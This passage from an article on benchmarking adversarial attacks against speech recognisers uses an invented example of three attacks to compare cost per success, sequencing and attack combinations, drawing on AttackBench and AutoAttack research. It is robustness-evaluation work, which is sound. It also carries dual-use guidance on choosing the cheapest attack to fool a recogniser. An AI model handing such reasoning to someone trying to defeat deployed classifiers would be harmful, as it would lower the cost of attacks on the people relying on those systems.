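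An evaluator would need to measure distortion on a scale suited to hearing and over a fixed range, such as signal-to-noise ratios from 40 down to 10 decibels. AttackBench extends its range until the best attack has fooled the classifier on every image, but a targeted attack on speech might never reach that point, because some long sentences may be impossible to produce in short recordings. The evaluator would also have to choose between averaging over decibels and over sound energy, since the two could rank attacks differently.

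Universal perturbations and generators would need a separate entry for preparation, because C would appear to have zero cost if the wrapper counted only the passes for each test recording. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) makes a similar separation in its survey of attacks on software that learns by trial and error, giving each attack separate figures for initial cost and execution cost. In that survey, universal perturbations have a high initial cost but need no forward or backward passes during the attack.

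For black-box attacks, evaluators would also need to count queries to the target separately. AttackBench doesn't yet include attacks that work without gradients, but Cinà and colleagues expect adding them to require few changes.

### Choosing between A, B and C

An attacker who needs one particular recording has little use for C unless someone else has already trained the generator or the attack has to work on live speech. A is the most likely to succeed, but it is faster on average to try B first and run A only if B fails. Because B succeeds 80% of the time, this reduces the average time from 3,600 seconds to 760, with a combined success rate of at least 98%. With a deadline of two minutes, only B is practical.

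If an attacker has many recordings and any of them will do, B takes 1.25 attempts and 50 seconds per success on average. C takes less total time once the attacker needs more than about 1,440 successes. But if the attacker has 10,000 recordings and needs 7,000 successes, C will produce only about 6,000, so B is the fastest single attack that produces enough.

A defender can start with a fast attack to disprove a designer's claim. If the claim is that attacks succeed on at most 10% of recordings, the defender can refute it by running B on 100 recordings, which takes about an hour. The defender needs A only if B and C fail, because the failure of a fast attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

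Even A may be too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check. The evaluator copies the defended model, changing it only enough to guarantee that an adversarial example exists. If the attack can't find any adversarial example in the copy, its failure against the original isn't good evidence of robustness.

An operator deciding how much to spend on protection should look closely at B, because each success costs less than 3 cents of computing at $2 per GPU-hour. But if B needs the recogniser's weights and the operator keeps them secret, an attacker's main cost is getting the weights or building a good enough substitute.

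### Running C, then B, then A

Running the fastest attack first and using slower ones only on the recordings where it fails could save a lot of time, but the saving depends on how often the slower attacks fail on the same recordings. The next table gives three possibilities for 10,000 recordings.

| How the results overlap | Recordings left for A | Combined success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
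| B succeeds wherever C does, and A wherever B does | 2,000 | 98% | 2,098 GPU-hours |
| The attacks fail independently | 800 | 99.8% | 864 GPU-hours |
| C and B together succeed on every recording | 0 | 100% | 42 GPU-hours |

The combined success rate varies by two percentage points, while the cost varies by a factor of 50. Average times can also be misleading, because the recordings C fails on are probably harder. B averages 40 seconds over all recordings, but if it succeeded on only half of the ones C fails on, it would average 70 seconds on them.

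If the evaluator has run every attack separately on the same recordings, they can work out the combined result from the logs. Suppose C succeeds on 60 of the 100 test recordings, B on 26 of the remaining 40, and A on 13 of the last 14. The combination succeeds on 99 and takes about 35 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for A alone. Starting with B and skipping C would take only 21 GPU-hours, because it avoids training C's generator, and would succeed on at least 98. For 10,000 recordings with the same proportions, including C reduces the total from 2,111 to 1,481 GPU-hours.

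The logs aren't enough if one attack builds on another. Attack A might start from attack B's last perturbation instead of from nothing, which could save time or leave A stuck where B was. The evaluator would then have to run the whole sequence.

For tests of defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a success for each input on which at least one attack works. They warn against combining nearly identical attacks, because these tend to add little.

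In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) extended AttackBench to combinations of attacks. They criticise the original benchmark for judging each attack alone and giving every attack the same budget. Their method divides one budget among several attacks. At each step, it makes whichever increase in an attack's share improves optimality most per extra pass. If the budget in the invented example were measured in GPU-hours, the method would choose B first for 100 recordings and C first for 10,000.

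The best single attacks don't always belong in the best combination. On ImageNet, PDPGD came second in AttackBench when the benchmark limited the largest change to any pixel. Scionis and colleagues' combination for the same measure included no PDPGD passes with a total budget of 4,000, but 3,500 with a budget of 12,000. Several other attacks in their combinations used only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely found a smaller perturbation.

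They chose the combinations using 17 defended classifiers and compared them with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of the 13 classifiers, depending on the measure of distortion. When that measure was total energy, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at its usual limit.

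Many of the differences were less than one percentage point, and the comparison probably favours the new method slightly. AutoAttack works at one distortion limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and drew straight lines between the results. They also measured optimality against the best results from their own pool of attacks. Unlike the combination of C, B and A in the example, their combinations can't stop at the first success, because another attack might find a smaller perturbation.

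### A reporting table

The next table shows the invented comparison, including the sequence worked out from the logs. All the attacks aim to make the recogniser output exactly a chosen sentence, have access to its weights and keep the signal-to-noise ratio at 30 decibels or more. The figures for 10,000 recordings assume the same success rates and times as in the test.

| | A | B | C | C, then B, then A |
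|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes on the same 100 recordings | 98 | 80 | 60 | 99 |
| Exact 95% interval | 93% to 100% | 71% to 87% | 50% to 70% | 95% to 100% |
| Preparation | none | none | 20 GPU-hours, one training run | 20 GPU-hours, one training run |
| Average time per recording after preparation | 3,600 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 526 seconds |
| Average passes through the recogniser after preparation | 10,000 | 110 | 0 | about 1,460 |
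| Cost per success, 100 recordings | 3,673 seconds | 50 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 1,259 seconds |
| Cost per success, 10,000 recordings | 3,673 seconds | 50 seconds | 12 seconds | 539 seconds |
| On the Pareto front of these four, 100 recordings | no | yes | no | yes |
| On the Pareto front of these four, 10,000 recordings | no | yes | yes | yes |
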